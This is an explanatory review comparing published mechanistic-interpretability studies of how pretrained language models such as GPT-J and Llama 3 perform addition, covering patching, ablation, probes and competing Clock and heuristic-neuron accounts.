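# How pretrained language models do arithmetic: a comparison of the published circuit studies

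## The arithmetic task, the parts of a transformer and the tests used on them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Many such models answer the prompt "36+59=" with "95" after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict general text, although nobody has built an addition routine into them. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, studies how they do it. Arithmetic suits the field well because every prompt has one right answer and an experimenter can change one number while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Since 2023, several research groups have looked for the *circuit* behind these answers, meaning the subset of a model's components found by experiment to account for its behaviour on one task.

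The published studies mostly agree on which components take part in arithmetic, but not on what those components compute. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a large collection of simple numerical rules, while *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes a rotation of periodic number codes. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so differences between models alone cannot explain the disagreement. Judging it requires knowing what the components are and what each kind of experiment can establish about them.

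### From prompt to answer

A *tokenizer* first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In most of the models under study, "36+59=" becomes four tokens: "36", "+", "59" and "=". The model looks up a vector for each token (4,096 numbers long in GPT-J) and passes the four vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the *residual stream*, and every layer adds to it:

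$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{l}$ is the output of its MLP.

*Attention heads* are the only components that carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every position it can read from, mixes their contents in those proportions, and writes the result at the current position. The models here are all *decoder-only* transformers, in which a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "36" never contains anything about 59. The position of "59" is the first where information about both operands (the numbers in the sum) can be combined. The model gives its answer from the *last token*, "=", so information about both numbers has to reach that position through attention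 heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers.

The *MLP*, or feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. If $x$ is the vector it reads, the plain version in GPT-J and Pythia computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sigma(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

and the gated version in Llama 3 computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \circ (xW_{\mathrm{in}})\big)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

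Each $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In both versions, $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ multiplies a vector of activations, one for each *MLP neuron*. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons per layer. Nikankin and colleagues rewrite the product as a sum over neurons, $\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n z_n v_n$, where $z_n$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $v_n$ is the matching row of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$. Each neuron therefore adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. If $v_n$ favours the numbers from 90 to 99, the neuron helps with "36+59=" whenever that prompt activates it.

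After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream at "=" and multiplies it by an *unembedding matrix* to get a score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. The model has answered correctly if "95" has the highest logit.

### Why most studies keep to single-token numbers

If a number is one token, the model gives the whole answer in one prediction at one position, and a single logit measures success. The range of single-token numbers depends on the tokenizer. Kantamneni and Tegmark report single tokens for 0 to 361 in GPT-J (with a preceding space), 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B and 0 to 999 in Llama 3.1. Nikankin and colleagues give a limit of 520 for both GPT-J and Pythia. The space may explain part of the discrepancy, since tokenizers of this kind can have separate tokens for a number with and without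 a space. The discrepancy does not affect sums of two-digit numbers, which never exceed 198.

Gemma 2 gives every digit its own token, so "36+59=" becomes six tokens and the answer takes two predictions, "9" and then "5". The model writes the tens digit first. Since 3+5 is only 8, it has to add the carry from 6+9 to get 9 before it has written the units digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that such a model needs additional mechanisms to combine the digits, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that their analysis might give different results for such models.

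The prompts differ slightly between studies, even for numbers that fit in a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark added instructions to the prompt because "a+b=" alone gave significantly worse results. With the instructions, they measured an accuracy of 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama 3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues used only the four tokens, with no worked examples, to keep components with no direct link to the calculation out of the circuit. Both groups ran their patching experiments only on prompts that the model answers correctly, so their circuits describe only how the model reaches right answers, and the evidence for GPT-J excludes roughly one sum in five.

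### Patching: replacing one activation with another

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, resample ablation, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique. For example, the clean prompt could be "36+59=", whose answer is 95, and the corrupted prompt "21+59=", whose answer is 80. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt, overwrites one activation with its stored value, and checks how far the output has moved from 80 towards 95.

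Kantamneni and Tegmark measure a patch's effect as a *logit difference*, the logit of the clean answer with the patch minus its logit without. When they replaced the entire residual stream at the first operand in GPT-J, the difference at the best layer was 8.34, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. Since probabilities are proportional to $e$ to the power of the logit, an increase of 8.34 makes the right answer about 4,200 times more probable relative to any token whose logit doesn't change. Only the first operand differs between the two prompts, so a patch that restores everything at its position should restore the answer. The 8.34 therefore serves mainly as a ceiling against which to compare the effects of smaller patches, such as one that uses a formula fitted to the activation.

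Nikankin and colleagues use a different yardstick. If $r$ is the right answer, $r'$ the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after the patch, the effect is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and raises that of the other answer from 0.01 to 0.30. The two ratios are 0.30/0.01 = 30 and 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the effect is their average minus one, 16. Most of it comes from dividing by the small starting probability, 0.01. An effect of 16 on this scale can't be compared directly with a logit difference of 8, because the two have different units. The ranking of components is less sensitive to the choice of measure. Nikankin and colleagues found that the same components ranked highest when they used logits instead of probabilities.

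The direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (*denoising*) tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (*noising*) tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not equivalent. Suppose one head moves 36 to the last token, another moves 59, and the corrupted prompt changes both numbers. Denoising either head alone doesn't restore the answer, because the other still moves the wrong operand, but noising either one breaks the answer. If two heads redundantly move the same number, noising one leaves the answer intact, and denoising one is enough to restore it. Kantamneni and Tegmark use denoising and Nikankin and colleagues use noising, so a component could matter in one study and not in the other even if neither study made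 a mistake.

A patch can only reveal components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. "36+59=" and "21+59=" differ only in the first operand, so patching between them reveals components that respond to that operand. Nikankin and colleagues draw the second prompt at random, for example pairing "226−68=" with "21+17=", so their patches can reveal components that handle either operand or the operator. Neither design can reveal components that do the same thing on every arithmetic prompt, such as any that recognise that a number should come next.

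Patching late components can also give ambiguous results. In a clean run, an MLP in layer 20 receives clean inputs from everything before it. If patching its output restores "95", the MLP may have computed the sum or just passed it on.

*Path patching* addresses this by restricting a patch to particular routes through the network. Ordinary patching measures a component's *total effect*, which splits into a *direct effect* on the logits and an *indirect effect* through later components. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) explains that the direct effect can be measured by subtracting the component's output from the final residual stream of the corrupted run and adding its output from the clean run. This leaves the outputs of later layers unchanged. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. An MLP with a large indirect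 effect and a small direct effect computes something that later components use, while one with the opposite profile writes the answer.

Studies differ, however, in what they count as "direct". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching in a study of a grammatical task in GPT-2, holds other attention heads fixed but recomputes the MLPs, so a "direct" path may run through any number of MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark count an influence through a later MLP as indirect. The choice could change the result considerably in arithmetic, where the MLPs appear to do most of the computation.

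Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the technique to test a whole explanation. The experimenter lists the paths the explanation treats as important, feeds an unrelated input into all the others, and measures how far the output moves on average. The *proportion explained* is one minus the ratio of this movement to the movement when every path receives the unrelated input. They tested the standard account of how a small two-layer model continues a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. The simplest version of the account explained 28.2%. A version with additional paths through the first layer reached 48.6%, so an account can name the right parts and still leave about half of their effect unexplained.

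Patching needs a separate run for every component, which becomes expensive for single neurons; GPT-J has more than 440,000 of them. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together from gradients. It multiplies the change in each activation between the two prompts by the slope of the output with respect to that activation:

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}}{\partial z}$$

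This assumes that the output responds linearly over the whole change, which may not be true in a non-linear network. It is best suited to choosing candidates for further testing. Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to select neurons, which they then tested by ablation.

### Ablation and faithfulness

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution instead of exchanging it. *Zero ablation* sets the activation to zero, and *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for most activations and can push the model into states that never occur in normal use. A drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on the component in some way, but not what it relied on it for, because ablation removes everything the component contributed.

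The absence of a drop after ablation is also weak evidence that a component doesn't matter, because some models contain backup components that become active when others fail. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's effect.

Researchers also use ablation in reverse, to check a finished circuit. They mean-ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance survives. This share is the circuit's *faithfulness*, and Nikankin and colleagues define it as

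$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}$$

$NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any token. $NL(M)$ is its value in the full model, which is always 1 on prompts the model answers correctly. $NL(c)$ is its value when only the circuit $c$ is intact, and $NL(\varnothing)$ is its value when every component is ablated. If $NL(\varnothing)$ is 0.40 and $NL(c)$ is 0.94, faithfulness is $(0.94 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) = 0.90$.

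On any single prompt, an $NL$ below 1 means that another token scored higher than the right answer, so a circuit can have high faithfulness and still get many sums wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compute the averages for mean ablation over arithmetic prompts only, so an ablated component still supplies whatever those prompts have in common. The circuit therefore has to explain why the model answers 95 rather than 80, but it doesn't have to explain why the model answers with a number.

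### Probes and the logit lens

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, trained to read some quantity from activations collected over many prompts. Unlike patching and ablation, it does not change the computation. Nikankin and colleagues, for example, trained a linear classifier for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. They used 80% of the correctly answered prompts for training and the rest for testing. A successful probe shows that the quantity is present in the activations, but not whether the language model uses it.

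Probing for sums requires caution for another reason. If the residual stream at "=" holds 36 and 59 separately, each readable as a linear function of the vector, then their sum is also a linear function of the vector. With little enough noise, a linear probe will output "95" before the model has added the two numbers.

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no training. It multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's own unembedding matrix, as if the vector were the final residual stream, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Applying it to the residual stream at each layer shows where "95" becomes the highest-scoring token. Nikankin and colleagues apply it to a neuron's fixed output direction $v_n$ to see which answers the neuron promotes. Because the method skips all later layers, it captures only a vector's direct effect on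 the output. A neuron that affects the answer through later neurons may therefore be essential even if its highest-scoring tokens look meaningless.

### Subspace alignment

All the tests so far treat a head, a neuron or a whole vector as the unit, but a model may spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that computes the logical "and" of two inputs. Its hidden units are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. If $h_1$ stood for the first input, then patching its value from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should make the network answer "true". Instead, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false".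 The network does represent the two inputs separately, but along directions rotated by 20 degrees from its neurons, and patching along those directions always produces the expected answer.

In a large model the rotation isn't known in advance, so *subspace alignment* (originally called distributed alignment search, or DAS) learns it. The experimenter first states a hypothesis, for example that the model stores the first operand as a separate variable. The method rotates the activation with a matrix $R$, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with those from another prompt, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ so that the model's answers match the hypothesis's predictions as often as possible. If the base prompt is "36+59=" and the other is "21+17=", swapping the first operand should give 21+59, or 80. The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share of swaps that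 give the predicted answer.

A high score is evidence that the model uses the subspace as the hypothesis predicts, which no probe can establish. But the variable may not have the form the hypothesis gives it. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the logical relation between two words, but closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words separately. Similarly, a subspace that appears to hold the sum 95 could turn out to hold 36 and 59.

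### The Clock and the Pizza

Two hypotheses about addition come from far smaller networks, trained on nothing but addition modulo a fixed number, where counting starts again at zero as on a clock face. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. It places each number $a$ on a circle at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, for five different values of $k$. Its attention and MLP layers then add the angles of the two operands through the identities

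$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

and its output matrix gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit made up of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, one for each frequency. For 36 and 59 every term peaks at $c = 95$, while elsewhere the terms largely cancel. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to chance, and removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the *Clock* and described a rival, the *Pizza*, in a network with modulus 59 and constant attention weights. The Pizza avoids the multiplications and starts from the average of the two points. Midpoints of pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the answer. The logit becomes $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and its first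 factor shrinks towards zero when the operands lie on opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

Neither result settles what a pretrained model does with "36+59=". A network that learns only modular addition can use all its weights for that task, and it can represent numbers on a circle because its answers wrap around. Modulo 59, for example, 36 + 59 is 36. A pretrained model has to return 95, using components that also process every other kind of text. The studies of small networks also don't offer a single prediction to test in pretrained models. Zhong and colleagues found that changes in width and attention strength can switch a network between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and that some networks run several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.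 Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues argue in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that Clock and Pizza are one abstract algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it is unclear whether such findings extend to general-purpose models. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that pretrained models use a form of the Clock, a claim that needs evidence from experiments on those models.

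## Patching experiments: which heads and layers matter

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) were the first to patch pretrained models on arithmetic, in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They looked for the places in the network where the answer comes from and did not test for the Clock or any other algorithm. They worked mainly with GPT-J and repeated the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

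### The route from the operands to the answer

They wrote the calculations as questions such as "How much is 36 plus 59?", with six wordings for each of the four operators and two solved examples before every question. All numbers were between 1 and 300. For each wording, they drew 50 pairs of questions with different operands. They stored the output of every attention layer and every MLP on one question, copied one output at a time into the run on the other, and measured the change with the formula that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. They treated each attention layer as a single unit, so the experiment could not separate the effects of individual heads.

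In GPT-J, the first layer's MLP had a large effect at the positions of the two operands, as expected, since only those tokens differ between the two questions and the first MLP shapes how the model represents them. The other large effects were at the last token, from attention in layers 11 to 18 and from the MLPs around layer 20. When Stolfo and colleagues changed the operator instead of the operands, the same components had large effects at the last token, as did early MLPs at the operator words.

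The order of the layers suggests that attention brings the operands to the last token and the MLPs there compute the result. But a large patching effect doesn't show whether a component holds the operands or the answer, because both change between the questions. Stolfo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that holds only the answer should then change nothing, while patching one that holds the operands should still have an effect. The effect of the MLPs around layer 20 fell sharply, while the effect of attention kept the same shape across layers and peaked at layer 13 in both experiments.

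The raw sizes of the effects in the two versions are hard to compare, however. If $x$ is the probability of the right answer after the patch divided by its probability before, the formula reduces for equal answers to

$$E = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2x}$$

A patch that halves the probability of the right answer then scores only 0.25, so effects would shrink even for a component that holds nothing but the operands. A fairer comparison is the late MLPs' share of the total. Stolfo and colleagues added up $\log(1+E)$ over the last-token MLPs in the second half of the network and divided by the same sum over all MLPs:

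| Model | Share when answers differ | Share when answers are equal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% |

The drop appears in every model, although LLaMA and Goat split numbers into digits and so were tested only on questions with one-digit answers. The drop is good evidence that the late MLPs hold something that depends on the answer and not on the operands separately. This could equally be the number itself or a feature such as "between 90 and 99" or "ends in 5", since any two sums that equal 95 share those features. The control therefore can't distinguish heuristic neurons from periodic number codes.

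The change from operands to answer also seems gradual. In GPT-J, the MLPs that mattered most at the last token were in layers 14 to 18 when the two prompts had the same answer, and in layers 19 and 20 when the answers differed.

GPT-J's late MLPs matter more for arithmetic than for producing numbers in general. When Stolfo and colleagues gave the model questions that state two quantities and ask for one of them, so that it only had to retrieve a number, the late MLPs' share was 8.7%. For factual questions, such as which country a city is the capital of, it was 4.2%. The role of the late MLPs also seems to depend on whether the model can do the task. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B relied mainly on its last MLP at the last token for questions with three operands. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these questions to about 40%, and the late MLPs' share grew from 13.5% to 24.7%.

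### Six heads for addition

Nikankin and colleagues patched every head and every MLP at each position in Llama 3-8B, Llama 3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, with operands up to 300. In Llama 3-8B, the MLPs had larger effects than the heads. The first MLP mattered at the operands and the operator, and the middle and late MLPs mattered at the last token, the same places that Stolfo and colleagues had found.

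The circuit for addition includes only six of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and three of those six are used for all four operators. On "36+59=", head 21 in layer 16 copies information from "36" to the last token, head 13 in layer 15 does the same for "59", and head 2 in layer 2 does so for "+".

The head that reads from "59" copies information about 59 alone, so the model first combines the two numbers at the last token. Information about 36 can already reach the "59" position, so the head could have been copying a finished sum. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by removing all earlier attention that moves information into the position each head reads from, and the circuit worked just as well. The first MLP also handles one token at a time, because no important head moves information between the operands before it. It probably adds numerical detail to each number before the heads copy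 it.

In Llama 3-8B, a single circuit with all the heads that any of the four operators needs has an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the operators. Separate circuits with six heads each reach 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division, while multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90. The search minimized the number of heads but kept the MLP layers, so these figures mainly test the heads and provide much less evidence about which MLPs are necessary. For addition, they show that the model can lose the specific contribution of more than a thousand heads with little damage.

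Nikankin and colleagues report similar circuits in the other three models, but the two older ones, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, get most of the problems wrong, so their circuits describe how they reach only a minority of their answers. With the same bare prompts, Llama 3-8B answers 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions correctly, compared with 23% and 9% for GPT-J and 30% and 4% for Pythia-6.9B.

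The probe results match the patching results on where the answer appears. In Llama 3-8B, the probes recovered the answer accurately only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on. By then the heads in layers 15 and 16 have moved both operands there, so the probes might be adding the operands rather than decoding an answer the model has computed. That is less likely because the training prompts appear to have covered all four operators, so the same two numbers can have different answers and a probe that only added them would often be wrong.

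### Swapping one operand or the operator

Nikankin and colleagues drew the second prompt at random, which mixes the effects of both operands and the operator. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) changed only one of these at a time. Their main model, GPT-NeoX-20B, has 44 layers and correctly answered 97% of their smaller additions and 79% of the larger ones, which used numbers up to 520. On a prompt such as "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", they replaced one attention layer's output at the last token with that layer's output on "78 + 93 =" or "78 − 62 =".

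In GPT-NeoX-20B, the answer was sensitive to swaps in layers 12 to 19. Replacing the operator's information at layer 14 alone lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. Attention in the middle layers thus delivers the inputs in this model too, but single-layer swaps can't show when the model stops needing attention.

Most of the evidence in the same study comes from the logit lens, which Baeumel and colleagues applied after every attention layer and every MLP. With this method, the operator appears at a much later layer. The token "+" became the top prediction after attention at layer 37 in 97.6% of the larger additions. If the operator first reached the last token at that layer, swapping it at layer 14 could not have had such a large effect. The logit lens detects information only once it has the form of an output token, and the model can evidently use the operator long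 before then.

This also weakens Baeumel and colleagues' inference that GPT-NeoX-20B moves one operand explicitly and represents the other in some implicit way, much as a function transforms one number according to another. They base this on the 64% of larger additions in which only one operand was ever the top prediction after an attention layer. But each layer has only one top prediction, so an operand in second place counts as absent. Nikankin and colleagues found a separate head for each operand in Llama 3-8B. GPT-NeoX-20B could also have separate heads and still produce the 64% figure.

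A model can bring the operands to its last token and still fail to add them. Baeumel and colleagues also studied GPT-2 XL, which got 8% of the smaller additions right and none of the larger ones. The logit lens showed operands at its last token too, but its predictions after attention layers and after MLPs looked much alike. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the two sets of predictions differed sharply, and operands never appeared among the top predictions after an MLP. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that arithmetic requires attention layers and MLPs to play different roles in this way. This remains a conjecture because they compared only two models, which also differ greatly in size. They say that further experiments would have to confirm that the MLPs rely on what attention delivers.

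### Two studies that start from the heads

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) emphasize attention heads more in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*. They studied LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, and called a head "key" if patching it lowered the logit of the right answer by more than 5%. Fewer than 5% of the heads qualified. In LLaMA2-7B, most of the key heads are in layers 12 to 17, and patching the strongest, head 22 in layer 12, lowered the logit by 14%.

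This study pairs its prompts differently from the others. The second prompt keeps the numbers but removes the calculation, so "42 plus 34 is equal to" becomes "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Patching a head that copied 42 the same way on both prompts would have no effect, even if the model needed that head. The key heads must therefore behave differently once "plus" is gone, and there is no reason to expect them to match the copying heads in Llama 3-8B. Some of the key heads still read mostly from the operands, and others mostly from the operator.

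Mean-ablating the ten strongest heads lowered accuracy by 69%, while removing randomly chosen heads changed it by about 2% at most. Removing key heads also lowered the model's score on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. Its score on humanities questions barely changed, from 42.9% to 42.6%, so the heads matter for calculation in particular. But ablation doesn't show that the heads do the adding, because accuracy would fall just as much if they only supplied the operands to the part of the model that adds.

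According to Zhang and colleagues, the heads pick out the operands and the operator, and the MLPs after them work out the result. They compared the vectors entering each MLP with the output directions of the number tokens. The similarity to the operands rose sharply between layers 12 and 17 and then declined. From layer 17 on, the MLPs increasingly added the direction of the right answer. On "4 + 3 =", 3 and 4 stood out at layers 17 and 19, then 6 and 1, and finally 7 from layer 22 on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first gets close to the answer and then refines it, though they traced this sequence for only one sum.

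Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the 32 strongest heads of LLaMA2-7B on mathematical problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, compared with 24.6% when they tuned the whole model. On SVAMP it rose to 55.8%, compared with 50.3%. Tuning the whole model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 46.0% to 40.5%, while tuning only the heads did not. The result is useful in practice but is weak evidence about the mechanism, because they did not tune 32 randomly chosen heads for comparison. Part of the gain may come from tuning few parameters rather than these particular ones.

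In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) set the parameters of each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads to zero in turn and tested the model on 1,600 questions with two-digit numbers. Accuracy fell by two points or less for 976 of the heads and by ten points or more for only three. Zeroing head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, and zeroing head 19 in layer 14 reduced accuracy on division from 51.4% to 13.8%.

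Yu and Ananiadou conclude from further tests that such heads store the parameters for memorised one-digit operations, such as 3 + 5 = 8. Removing the addition head lowered accuracy by similar amounts for numbers of one, two and three digits (46.5%, 58.4% and 52.5%). The drop was also similar whether the next digit depended on a carry (57.1%) or not (59.2%). They argue that if the head only handled carries, accuracy on sums without a carry should have fallen much less. This is a good argument against a carrying head, but a head that only brings digits or the operator to the last token would produce the same pattern, because every sum requires them.

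Yu and Ananiadou describe the results for GPT-J as similar to those for Llama-7B, but the match is weaker for addition. Removing one head cuts GPT-J's accuracy on subtraction from 78.6% to 41.8%. Its accuracy on addition starts at 97%, and removing any one of the five most important heads leaves it at 94% or higher. Either GPT-J has several heads that can perform the same role in addition, or it has no counterpart to Llama-7B's addition head.

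### Whether the heads or the MLPs do the adding

All five studies support the same outline. Early MLPs process each number at its own position. Heads, mostly in the middle layers, then bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and the MLPs from those layers onward produce the answer. Zhang and colleagues' finding that early MLPs have almost no effect is an apparent exception. They patched only at the last token and held all other heads fixed, so nothing an early MLP computes at the position of a number such as "36" could have reached the answer in their experiment.

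The disagreement over heads and MLPs is partly about words. Stolfo and colleagues call their measure an "indirect effect", but every later component can respond to the patch, so it is a total effect in the sense used for path patching. Zhang and colleagues describe their heads as "directly affecting" the answer. In their summary of the algorithm, they freeze every other component, but in their detailed description they freeze only the other heads and leave the routes through MLPs open. Under the detailed description, a head that influences the answer only by feeding an MLP still counts as having a direct effect. If the heads feed the MLPs, we would then expect one study to find large effects for heads and another to find them for MLPs.

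Yu and Ananiadou come closest to separating the two routes. For each one-digit addition and subtraction, they looked for the neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most when they removed the addition head. On "3+5=", these neurons were in layers 19, 25 and 28, and their output directions favour "8" and "eight". Removing the head reduced the strongest neuron's activation from 6.21 to 0.95. They then left the head in place and silenced the top 99 neurons for each prompt, which reduced accuracy by 100%. Silencing all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31 instead reduced it by only 3.9%.

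Part of this effect follows from how Yu and Ananiadou chose the neurons, since silencing the ones that contribute most to the correct answer is bound to reduce accuracy. Still, if the head contributed enough to the answer directly, some correct answers should have survived while it was intact. None did, so most of its influence must pass through the neurons. Yu and Ananiadou call the head the "root cause" of the prediction and the neurons the "direct cause".

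Their fine-tuning results also support this. They tuned one attention layer of Llama-7B at a time with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In layers 1 to 9, tuning raised accuracy on two-digit arithmetic from 63% to about 90%, and the activations of the 50 most important late neurons rose by 42% on average. In layers 17 to 30, accuracy improved less, and those activations rose by only 2%. The heads that Zhang and colleagues tuned may have helped in the same way, by giving later MLPs better inputs.

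The apparent disagreement over whether heads or MLPs matter comes mostly from which routes each experiment left open. The head counts are also compatible, because the studies used different methods. Zhang and colleagues counted every head above a threshold, while Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set that preserves performance. Yu and Ananiadou removed one head at a time, which can miss heads that have a backup.

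Whether some heads store sums is still disputed. A head that reads from both "3" and "5" can write a mixture of the two number codes, but only the attention weights in that mixture depend on the pair. A table of one-digit sums needs a response to the pair itself, which an MLP neuron can give. Llama-7B's addition head is therefore more likely to deliver inputs than to store results, but this doesn't settle the question.

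Applying the equal-answer control to single heads could settle whether a head carries the operands or the result. A head that carries the result should have the same content on 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, while one that carries the operands should not. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yu and Ananiadou ran this test. Kantamneni and Tegmark later sorted GPT-J's heads by what they carry and found that most carry the operands but a few appear to carry the sum, so carrying operands may not be the heads' only role.

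## Ablation experiments: when the operands reach the last token

Single-layer swaps like those of Baeumel and colleagues can't show how late the model can start transferring the operands or when it stops needing attention. Testing this requires blocking communication between tokens across a range of layers and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) did this in *All for One*, mainly with Llama-3-8B. Yan (2026) used different interventions on the same model in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*.

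### Paring the network down in three steps

Mamidanna and colleagues looked for how little communication between token positions a model needs to answer correctly. They developed their circuit on sums of three numbers, such as "36 + 59 + 20 = ", with operands from 0 to 100 and single-token answers. They number the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

They first removed everything that a position learns about the other numbers in the early layers. After layer $l$, they replaced the vector at each position $i$ with its average over prompts $x'$ that have the same token there but random numbers elsewhere:

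$$\tilde{h}_i^{l} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[h_i^{l}(x') \,\big|\, x'_i = x_i\big]$$

In *context-aware mean ablation*, Mamidanna and colleagues replace a token's vector with an average over many prompts. On "36+59=", the vector at "59" is replaced with an average over "4+59=", "71+59=" and so on, so it still identifies 59 as the second number of an addition but contains nothing about 36. The vector at "=" is replaced with an average over all pairs of numbers. Llama-3-8B kept its accuracy when the ablation covered layers 0 to 14, but lost it abruptly when layer 15 was included.

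Next, they restricted attention in the remaining layers so that every position except the last could attend only to itself and to the marker at the beginning of the text. Accuracy did not fall, so the model doesn't need to move information between the operand positions in those layers either.

Finally, Mamidanna and colleagues reduced the number of layers in which the last token could attend to other positions, and found that two layers, 15 and 16, were enough. With all three restrictions in place, Llama-3-8B still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model gets right. They use this share as their measure of faithfulness, which is stricter than the logit-based measure used by Nikankin and colleagues.

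The result depends heavily on the type of ablation. Mamidanna and colleagues tried four other ways of isolating the positions in the early layers, such as running each token through those layers alone or letting it attend only to itself and the beginning-of-sequence token. Faithfulness was zero every time. Early attention must therefore supply information the model needs, but this information can be the same for all prompts of one type, such as the fact that a number is part of an addition.

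This would also explain the results of *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025), which ablated attention one layer at a time in LLaMA 3.2-3B. Ablating layer 0 made 95.7% of the answers wrong and ablating layer 1 made 42.2% wrong, while ablating layers after 19 had little effect. Ablating a whole attention layer removes this shared context along with any information about particular numbers, so the large effects in early layers don't show that the operands are already moving to the last token.

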